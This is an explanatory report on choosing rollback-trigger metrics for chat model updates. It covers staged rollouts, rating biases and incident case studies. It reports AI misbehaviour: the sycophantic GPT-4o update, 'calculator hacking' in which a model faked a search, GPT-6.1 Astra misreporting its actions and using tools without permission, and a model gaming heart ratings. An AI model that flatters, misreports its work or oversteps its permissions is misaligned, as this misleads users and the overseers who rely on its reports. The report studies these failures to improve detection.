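# Choosing rollback-trigger metrics for chat model updates

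## What is a rollback trigger, and what must it decide?

Companies that run chat products such as ChatGPT or Claude change the model behind them several times a year. Some of these updates make the model worse in ways that testers missed. The usual remedy is a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. A rollback trigger is a rule, set in advance, that a particular measured change will start a rollback or an urgent review. Writing one means choosing a metric, a threshold and a response. The metric is the easy part for most software but the hard part for a chat model, because the model can fail badly while the service around it runs perfectly.

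### How an update reaches users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually updates a chat model. Engineers start with a pre-trained model, which has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Before any customer uses the candidate, the company tests it offline with question sets on maths, coding and chat, and with safety evaluations that can block a launch. In-house experts also spend hours talking to the model.

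The next step is a small A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new model while others, the control arm, keep the old one. OpenAI's A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

If the results look good, the company releases the update more widely, often through a staged rollout, giving it to a growing share of users with checks between the steps. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a five-day example from Uber. The new version goes to 1% of users, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. During the first four stages, a control arm of equal size keeps the old version. At 100% there is no control arm left, so the company can compare the new version only with past data.

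Last month's average is a poor baseline for a new model. Canarying is the software industry's word for trying a change on a small part of a live service first, and Google's *Canarying Releases* warns against judging such a change by before-and-after figures, because time is one of the largest sources of change in any metric. For a Monday release, for example, those figures would compare a working day with a weekend. Chat models have the same problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. For the median category, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. The change of model made the bigger difference only among the categories with the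 largest swings. OpenAI was also editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) during these periods, which makes the finding harder to interpret. A control arm running under the same edited prompt would have cancelled out most of the effect of those edits, which a comparison with last month's average cannot do.

Some staged releases have no randomised control arm. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This limits how many people a fault can reach, but it is much less useful for measurement. Organisations with early access presumably ask for different things than the average subscriber does, so a difference in failure rates could come from either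 the model or the customers.

### Launching, widening and withdrawing

A company makes three decisions along this path, and each needs different evidence.

The launch decision comes first, and the developer must show that the update is fit to release. This decision rests mostly on offline tests and expert judgement, and a serious doubt is reason enough to wait. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI chose in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI therefore had nothing to roll back.

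Before widening a rollout, say from 5% of users to 20%, a team needs evidence that the update is not doing appreciable harm. Guardrail metrics, which must not get worse whatever else the update improves, provide this evidence. The team has to set a limit on how much harm it will tolerate, because no finite sample can show that harm is exactly zero. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify does this. Let δ be the true difference between the new version and the old on a metric where higher is better, and let ε be the largest drop the company will tolerate. The guardrail test starts from the assumption that δ ≤ −ε, meaning that the harm is at least as large as the limit. The update passes only if the data reject that assumption.

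Spotify's test for deterioration, used to decide on withdrawal, starts from the opposite assumption, that the update does no harm (δ ≥ 0), and raises an alarm only if the data reject it. With little data, neither test gives a result. Suppose a company will tolerate a drop of one percentage point in the share of conversations that users rate as good. After a day the estimated drop is 0.4 points, but the range of uncertainty runs from a drop of 1.5 points to a rise of 0.7. The company cannot show that the update is safe enough to widen or harmful enough to withdraw, so it holds the rollout where it is. Now suppose that more data narrow the range to a drop of between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The whole range is within the tolerated limit, but it also indicates that the update is worse than the old model, so the guardrail test passes and the deterioration alarm goes off. This can easily happen at Spotify,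 which also checks every guardrail metric for deterioration. Cases like this are a good reason for companies to write down in advance what they will do for every possible combination of results, as Schultzberg and colleagues recommend.

A concern that would have stopped a launch may not be enough to force a rollback days later on the same evidence, because after launch somebody has to show harm. A trigger can soften this by starting an urgent review on weaker evidence than a rollback requires.

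A staged rollout also differs from an ordinary A/B test in when the data are analyzed. According to Zhao and colleagues, an ordinary A/B test is analyzed once, at the end, to determine whether a feature is successful, while a staged rollout is monitored throughout to detect whether the feature is causing a regression. Checking an ordinary test repeatedly produces false alarms, so they use a sequential test, a statistical test that a company can check continuously without raising the stated false-alarm rate.

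*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) similarly distinguishes between the stages of a rollout at LinkedIn. The early stages limit damage, and the paper advises teams not to wait at 5% of users for statistically significant results. It reserves precise measurement for the 50% stage, where the comparison between the two groups has the most statistical power, and recommends staying there for at least a week. This advice is sensible for a fault that shifts an average, but it works less well for a rare and grave failure in a chat model. A day without incident at 5% does little to rule out such a failure, which reaches ten times as many people at 50%.

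### Two ways to be wrong

A rollback trigger can cause a needless rollback, withdrawing a sound update because a metric moved by chance or for some unrelated reason, or it can miss a regression and leave a harmful update in place. Adjusting the threshold to make one error less likely makes the other more likely, and the two errors harm different people.

A needless rollback wastes engineers' time and delays the company's work, and users lose whatever the update had improved. Google warns that operators start to ignore or disable a check that produces too many false alarms, so frequent false alarms also lead to missed regressions.

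Changing the model is also hard on some users in itself. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the weeks around two major chatbot updates. In the ChatGPT forums, the share of negative posts rose from 20% in the 30 days before the GPT-5 update of August 2025 to 33% in the 30 days after. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone". Reddit posters are not typical users, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and the study did not look at rollbacks. Still, a rollback takes away a model that some people have begun to like, and a company that switches back and forth does this repeatedly.

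Users suffer most of the harm from a missed regression. When OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, a fault that harms one in 100,000 each week would harm 50 people a week when the update has reached 1% of users, and 5,000 after full release. Many of them would never complain, and the company might see no effect on its revenue for months, if ever. A company that weighs the two errors only by their effect on itself will therefore tend to set its triggers too loosely.

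A slow rollout can do more damage than a fast one and still fail to detect it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a change cuts revenue by 1%. Running it for two weeks at 10% of users loses more revenue than running it for two days at 50% (the equivalent of 1.4 days at full traffic, compared with 1.0), and they say only the two-day test has enough data to detect the loss. The same calculation applies when a change harms users.

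### Why server alarms are not enough

In ordinary software, the decision to roll back can often be automated. For example, in Amazon SageMaker, a service for hosting machine-learning models, an operator sets alarms before an update. If one trips during the monitoring period, SageMaker returns all traffic to the old version. The sample alarms in AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* cover the rate of failed requests, averaged over ten-minute periods, and response time, averaged over five-minute periods with a limit of 100 milliseconds.

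Slack found that its own changes had set off 73% of the incidents that affected customers. *Deploy Safety* describes the company's resulting goals, which were to detect and repair problems within 10 minutes automatically or 20 minutes manually, and to detect a bad change before it reached 10% of the fleet. By January 2025, hours of customer impact had fallen 90% from their peak. Slack had many projects under way at once, but it reports that the dramatic improvement came after it introduced automatic rollbacks. With the earlier alerts, people still had to roll back changes by hand.

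All this works because a failed or slow request is nearly always a real problem for the person who made it. But a chat model can return a false, flattering or dangerous answer in half a second with no error. Williams and colleagues describe a fault they call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The fault appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies they checked, and it would not show up as a server error.

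Response time can improve while answers get worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in March 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming assistant, to shorten long waits. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later. An alarm on response time would not have gone off, because shorter waits count as an improvement on that metric.

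Companies still need server alarms, which catch crashes and overloads quickly and with little overhead. They also need to measure what the model wrote or how it affected the reader.

### What a good trigger metric needs

A rollback metric must respond quickly enough to inform the decision to roll back. Google advises calculating a metric over a period no longer than the trial, which rules out 28-day retention as a trigger for a five-day rollout. But Xu and colleagues caution that one day of data is biased towards heavy users, because they turn up first.

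The company must also know beforehand which direction of change is bad, because the tests that Schultzberg and colleagues use are one-sided. More crashes are obviously bad, but a person who sends a chatbot more messages may be getting a lot out of it or may be asking the same question a third time. Refusals may rise because the model is turning away more of the dangerous requests, or because of more false refusals, where it declines a request that it should have answered. An ambiguous metric can justify an investigation but should not reverse a release on its own.

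The company must also be able to attribute the change in the metric to the update. One of AWS's sample alarms pools errors from the old and new servers, so faults on the old ones can stop a good deployment, as the documentation notes. Complaints are harder to trace than server errors. During a run of faults in August and September 2025, Anthropic knew that reports of poor answers were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Recording which model version and servers produced each disputed reply would help. A control arm helps more, because it shows how many complaints would have come in without the update.

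Metrics that are fast, clear and traceable still tend to fail on coverage, because they may not measure the harm in question. A classifier for sexual content, for example, will not detect calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 and which OpenAI was not tracking at the time. Adding metrics covers more harms but also brings more false alarms. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, while Google suggests perhaps a dozen metrics at most, since each one needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour and regular upkeep.

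Finally, a trigger metric should be one that the company did not train the model to raise. OpenAI broke this rule with the April 2025 GPT-4o update, when it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training and then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating in an A/B test. Good ratings in that test partly reflected the training's success at raising ratings, whether or not the answers served users better. A fall in ratings would still be a strong warning, because it would have happened despite training to raise them.

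Companies can base rollback triggers on four kinds of live signal. User feedback is the ratings people give to replies and the complaints they make, inside the product or in public. Refusal rates measure how often the model declines a request. Safety classifiers automatically label messages or replies as breaking a safety rule, and a language model used this way is also called a grader. Engagement metrics measure how much people use the product, for example by days active or messages sent. Companies usually read them together with retention, the share of users who come back within a set period.

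## What raised the alarm when chat models went wrong?

Companies have published detailed accounts of several chat model failures, and in nearly all of them users or staff noticed the fault before any metric showed it. The most detailed account is of the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, then began to withdraw it four days later.

### The GPT-4o update

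The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including a new use of user feedback, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person between conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal in training. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. The updated model complimented people extravagantly, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

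There was little warning before launch. Offline tests, including those for behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who got the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. The only concerns came from expert testers, experienced model designers who have long informal conversations with each candidate. OpenAI calls these conversations "vibe checks". The testers judge whether a model comes across as helpful and respectful, which is partly a matter of taste. Some felt that the new model was slightly off, but they were worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work had not yet produced a launch test.

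The company therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against two sets of good results. It launched the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers built many candidate updates, picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, although people may also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them. Model Behavior, the team responsible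 for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review. In that case, the review missed a specific warning from inside the company, which is worse than missing a vague one.

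OpenAI's decision looks more foolish now than it would have at the time. Testers who know a model well will probably dislike something about almost any change in its tone, and OpenAI's account does not include how often they had misgivings about updates that turned out fine. If they object to half of all updates, OpenAI can learn very little from an objection. But OpenAI had a particular reason to listen to them in April, because they were not judging HH by the user ratings that OpenAI had trained it to raise.

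OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. For the next two days it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Complaints began right away, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. As a joke, one person proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT saw potential in the plan. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI clearly saw that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it started a full rollback. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable. The older version was back for everyone around Tuesday 29 April.

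Neither account establishes why a model that pleased people in a test annoyed so many a few days later, but the two groups of people were different. An A/B test averages over everyone in it, including those who enjoy a compliment and think no more about it. The public complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. A full release also lets people compare the responses they get. Someone may be pleased when ChatGPT calls them a genius, but once a thousand people have posted the same compliment online, they can all see that it means nothing. OpenAI's account gives no ratings for that weekend, and the average may well have stayed high while the complaints came in. If so, a rollback trigger based on average ratings would have left the update in place.

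The fast rollout made things worse. This update was reaching all users by its third day, whereas an update on Uber's five-stage schedule is still at 20% of users at the third stage. A slower rollout would have spared many people, but it would also have produced fewer complaints, which might have taken longer to notice.

The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding.

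GG was presumably also the model in the control arm when OpenAI tested HH. If anyone had measured flattery, the test could have shown that HH flattered people more than GG did, but not that GG already flattered them too much. Any rollback trigger that compares an update only with its predecessor has this weakness. A company could release five updates in a row, each slightly more flattering than the last, without any of them triggering a rollback.

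An earlier warning came in March 2025, when Altman and other executives received a run of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were then searching for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress, so the company didn't know how common such conversations were.

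### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, such as hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception and personality problems. It would do so even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or testers' judgement, and even if the A/B results were good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track overall progress.

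OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers, improve its offline and A/B tests, and let volunteers try some updates before release. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it now promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, it had said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback and let users choose from several default personalities.

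OpenAI's sycophancy test was overdue. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too. But such a test covers only the fault OpenAI had just discovered, and the company acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything.

Nearly all of these promises concern the decision to launch. Neither statement sets a threshold at which OpenAI would withdraw a model that people are already using. Another model like HH would be less likely to launch, but if one did, the company would still depend on people noticing the fault and complaining.

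### Faults outside the model

A chat product can also get worse without any change to the model. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic dates the first to 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

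The other two bugs date from 25 and 26 August. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other came from new code for choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). The new code exposed an older compiler fault that sometimes made the system drop the most likely token.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a misrouted request was twice as likely as a normal one to lead to a complaint. Total complaints would rise by only 0.8% if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, which nobody would notice, but by 16% if 16% were misrouted. Negative reports did spike on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change,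 which had seemed routine.

The share of requests also understated how many people the fault affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others had no trouble, and their reports contradicted each other. For a fault like this, the number of affected users indicates the harm better than the number of bad replies.

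Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small "canary" releases, but its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules made the investigation harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. A complaint warned the company that something was wrong and also let engineers read an example.

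By late August the reports had become frequent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. It rolled back the change behind the stray characters on 2 September. On 4 September it deployed a fix for the routing and rolled back the token-selection code for Claude Haiku 3.5. It rolled back the same code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same bug. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the matter as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. Anthropic also added tests for unexpected characters and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

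Elon Musk's company xAI had a much more conspicuous failure in July 2025 with Grok, its chatbot that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's timeline. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that runs before the model brought back outdated instructions. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and temporarily disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the instructions had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

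Grok's replies praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of them several hours later, amid growing outrage (ARY News, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, 2025). The replies were probably easier to detect because anyone on X could read them, whereas only the recipient would have seen such a reply in a private chat. A safety classifier can also recognise overt hate speech fairly well, so an automatic alarm could in principle have gone off overnight.

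xAI blamed the instructions and cleared the model. In the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company describes the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". For the people reading Grok's replies this made no difference. It does matter for the design of a trigger, because reverting the model would have fixed nothing.

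### The protest over GPT-5

OpenAI faced public complaints in April 2025 about a model that had become worse, and equally loud complaints four months later about a model that was better in some important ways.

On Thursday 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some users had lost a model they relied on for work, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper, less capable models. Others felt they had lost a companion. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On Sunday, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return and wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake.

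The timing was almost the same as in April, with a Thursday release and a decision to change course by Sunday. But this time OpenAI was bringing back the model line whose flattery had embarrassed it in the spring. GPT-5 was less inclined to validate everything a user wrote. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

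A trigger that counted complaints could not have distinguished between these two cases, so somebody had to read the complaints. In April, people posted examples of absurd answers, which pointed to a fault in the update. In August, many described what they missed about the old model. Their loss was real, and OpenAI could have avoided much of it by giving notice, but it was not a reason to withdraw GPT-5. OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default and offered GPT-4o alongside it, which suited the problem reasonably well.

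It is also hard to judge from a protest how many people share its view. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, according to Analytics Insight's *GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 No Longer Available on ChatGPT*. Newer models had come out since August 2025, so this figure can't show how many people cared then. But ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users that August, and even 0.1% of them would be 700,000 people, more than enough to fill a forum with complaints.

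### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic next received quality complaints about Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Again there were three overlapping causes. One was a lower default amount of reasoning, which the company introduced on 4 March and reversed on 7 April. Anthropic had first tried to keep the change by adding notices and a selector that made it easier to turn the reasoning back up, but most users stayed on the lower setting. Anthropic acted on the complaints, although usage alone could have been read as a sign that users were content. This was probably the right decision, since many people never change a default setting, whether or not they like the results.

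The second cause was a bug that Anthropic shipped on 26 March. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released a fix on 10 April.

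This bug probably left a trace in ordinary server data. Each time the software discarded the reasoning, the next request missed the cache, meaning it could not reuse work that Anthropic's servers had stored from earlier turns. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. An alarm on the cache-miss rate in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug sooner, even though that rate doesn't measure answer quality.

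The third cause was an instruction, added to the system prompt on 16 April, to keep Claude's final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Anthropic found the fault only after complaints about Claude Code prompted it to run a broader set of offline evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

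Anthropic had now had two similar incidents in eight months. Both times, early reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and because each change affected a different slice of traffic, the overall effect looked like a vague, general decline. This time the API, through which developers use Claude directly, was unaffected, so testing the model on its own would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's new measures include having more staff use the public version of Claude Code and releasing changes more gradually when they might make Claude less capable.

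The other 2026 account, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, concerns a more trivial fault in ChatGPT itself. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started counting the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming and did not investigate further until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed a bigger increase.

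A second analysis led to "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the model for it with a reward signal that happened to favour metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to replies outside that personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. No evaluation score had collapsed and no training metric had spiked. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, about four months after first seeing the pattern. By then it was already training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

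Mentioning goblins is too harmless to justify a rollback, but a reward for one optional feature could spread a harmful habit in the same way, and the first signs might be just as slight. If OpenAI had broken the word counts down by personality in November, the results might well have pointed to the cause. The average over all of ChatGPT hid most of the pattern, much as the average over all Sonnet 4 requests did at Anthropic.

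### The incidents compared

The times below are measured from the release of each change. Detection is the moment the company recognised a real problem, and that moment is often known only approximately.

| Account | Fault | What exposed it | Time to detection | Time to reversal | What stayed normal or improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User complaints and internal monitoring | 3 days | 3 days to the prompt change; about 5 to full rollback | Offline tests and A/B results |
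| Anthropic | Misrouted requests, August 2025 | User reports | About 3 weeks | 30 days to the first fix | Internal evaluations |
| Anthropic | Stray characters, August 2025 | Investigation after user reports | Up to 8 days | 8 days | Internal evaluations |
| Anthropic | Faulty token selection, August 2025 | Investigation and further user reports | Up to 10 days | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5; 18 for Opus 3 | Internal evaluations |
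| Engadget, quoting xAI | Extremist Grok replies, July 2025 | Bad replies in public view | Overnight | 16 hours, by disabling the bot | Not stated |
| Platformer | Sudden loss of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Public complaints | At most 3 days | 3 days to the announcement of its return | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Less reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | User complaints | Not stated | 34 days | Response time |
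| Anthropic | Lost reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | User complaints | More than a week | 15 days | Code reviews, software tests and staff use |
| Anthropic | Length limit in Claude Code, April 2026 | Broader evaluations after complaints | Up to 4 days | 4 days | Weeks of internal tests |
| OpenAI | Goblins in ChatGPT, November 2025 | User complaints and a researcher's hunch | Within the month | About 4 months, by retiring Nerdy | Evaluations and training metrics |

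Companies reacted within hours or days when a fault was obvious from a single screenshot, as with Grok's posts or ChatGPT's praise for the cereal cafe. They took weeks when the fault affected only part of the traffic and each bad answer looked like an ordinary mistake. Complaints are therefore a reasonable trigger for obvious faults that reach many people, but a company that relies on them to catch subtler faults can expect delays.

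In seven of the ten rows, the fault was in the instructions, servers or software around the model. A company that watches closely only after releasing a new model would not have been doing so during most of these incidents. A company needs to run its metrics all the time, whichever ones it chooses, and record every change that could affect an answer, including routine changes.

### What the public record leaves out

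These incidents can't show whether users or alarms catch more bad updates, because companies tend to publish such accounts when users have already noticed a problem and want an explanation. When an automatic alarm stops an update at 1% of users, hardly anyone outside the company hears of it. Suppose that alarms catch 90 of every 100 faults, users catch the other ten, and the company writes publicly only about those ten. The public record would still look much like the table above. The incidents show that particular metrics missed particular faults, but not how often those metrics succeed.

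Faults that nobody recognised are missing too. GG, the March version of GPT-4o, was nearly one of these. It was too flattering, but it drew far less attention than HH, and OpenAI made it the default again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that over that spring and summer ChatGPT readily agreed with some people who then came to serious harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, or which version was responsible for which harm. But they suggest that complaints can miss this kind of fault, because someone who believes a chatbot's flattery has no reason to report it.

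Studying how users react during conversations can reveal more of the failures they don't report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an approach at OpenAI in which reasoning models look for signs of unknown misbehaviour in users' responses. This should help find answers that irritate or confuse people who never press a feedback button. It seems less likely to help with flattery, since a pleased user gives little sign that anything is wrong.

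Faults that a company catches before launch also usually stay private. One exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision after the Wall Street Journal had reported it earlier that day. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned an October launch, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing.

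Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the new model was less prone to laziness than earlier ones but worse in two other respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and having it persist when it meets an obstacle.

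Before the HH launch in April 2025, the test results were good and the doubters had only their impressions. This time OpenAI had two evaluations on which the new model did worse than its predecessor, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI had also promised in 2025 to let concerns about deception block a launch, although the reports do not establish that this promise decided the matter.

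If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, live signals might have been slow to expose the deception. Users can't complain about an action they don't know the model took, and some would probably have given a thumbs-up to a task that seemed finished.

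## What do ratings and complaints measure?

A thumbs-up records that one person chose to approve of one reply. It doesn't show whether the reply was correct, or what the many people who gave no rating thought of theirs. Complaints are just as incomplete. Both can help a company decide whether to roll back an update, but only if it knows who sends them and why.

### Who rates, and when

Few users rate chatbot replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, received a Love reaction, a heart that users can choose by holding a finger on a reply. The hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and users often gave them as a warm way of ending a chat. Someone who looks up a tax rule and leaves is probably missing from such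 data.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. They caution that these differ from ordinary traffic and may over-represent problematic conversations. The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people report fewer of them, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common.

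A change in who rates can look like a change in quality. Suppose 80,000 of every 100,000 replies please the reader, and 1% of readers leave a rating, whether pleased or not. The company gets 800 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, so 80% of ratings are positive. Then an update makes the model end its replies more warmly, and pleased readers become twice as likely to rate. The company now gets 1,600 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. The positive share rises to 89%, although no more readers are pleased than before.

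The same shift can hide a decline. If the update pleases only two-thirds of readers, but those readers rate twice as often as before, the positive share of ratings stays at 80% while thumbs-down rise from 200 to 333 per 100,000 replies. A company should therefore divide thumbs-down by all replies, not by all ratings.

An A/B test does not remove this bias. It assigns users to models at random, but they still choose whether to rate a response after reading it.

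### The biases Meta found

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained smaller models to predict user signals such as thumbs-up, hoping to use the predictions as rewards in training. They found four biases that made these predictions easy to exploit, and each could also distort a comparison between two versions of a chat model.

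Feedback often comes late. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question, then reacted to the concrete answer that followed. An update that asks more questions before answering could get fewer thumbs-up per reply even if its final answers improve.

Thumbs-up are also more common at the end of a conversation, when people and chatbots exchange thanks and good wishes. In Han and colleagues' training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. When they trained a model to get hearts, it started saying goodbye to people who had not finished talking.

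The share of ratings that are positive differs widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive in role-play and 60% in image generation, and each use provides half of all ratings. The overall figure is then 75%. If an update attracts more role-play, and role-play then provides 70% of ratings, the overall figure rises to 81% even though ratings have not improved in either use. Comparing the old and new models within each use avoids mistaking this shift for an improvement.

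Finally, ratings also reflect earlier turns. Meta's prediction models gave too much weight to how the user had felt earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply. If a company switches someone to a new model halfway through a conversation, a thumbs-down may be about something the old model wrote. Leaving such conversations out of the comparison is safer.

Nie and colleagues observed these biases in a product built for entertainment and companionship, and they don't report how large the biases were. In a small study, they also found that predicted thumbs-up agreed well with a model trained on paid annotators' judgements. So the signal has some value, but they chose not to use it directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

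### Why thumbs-down is the better alarm

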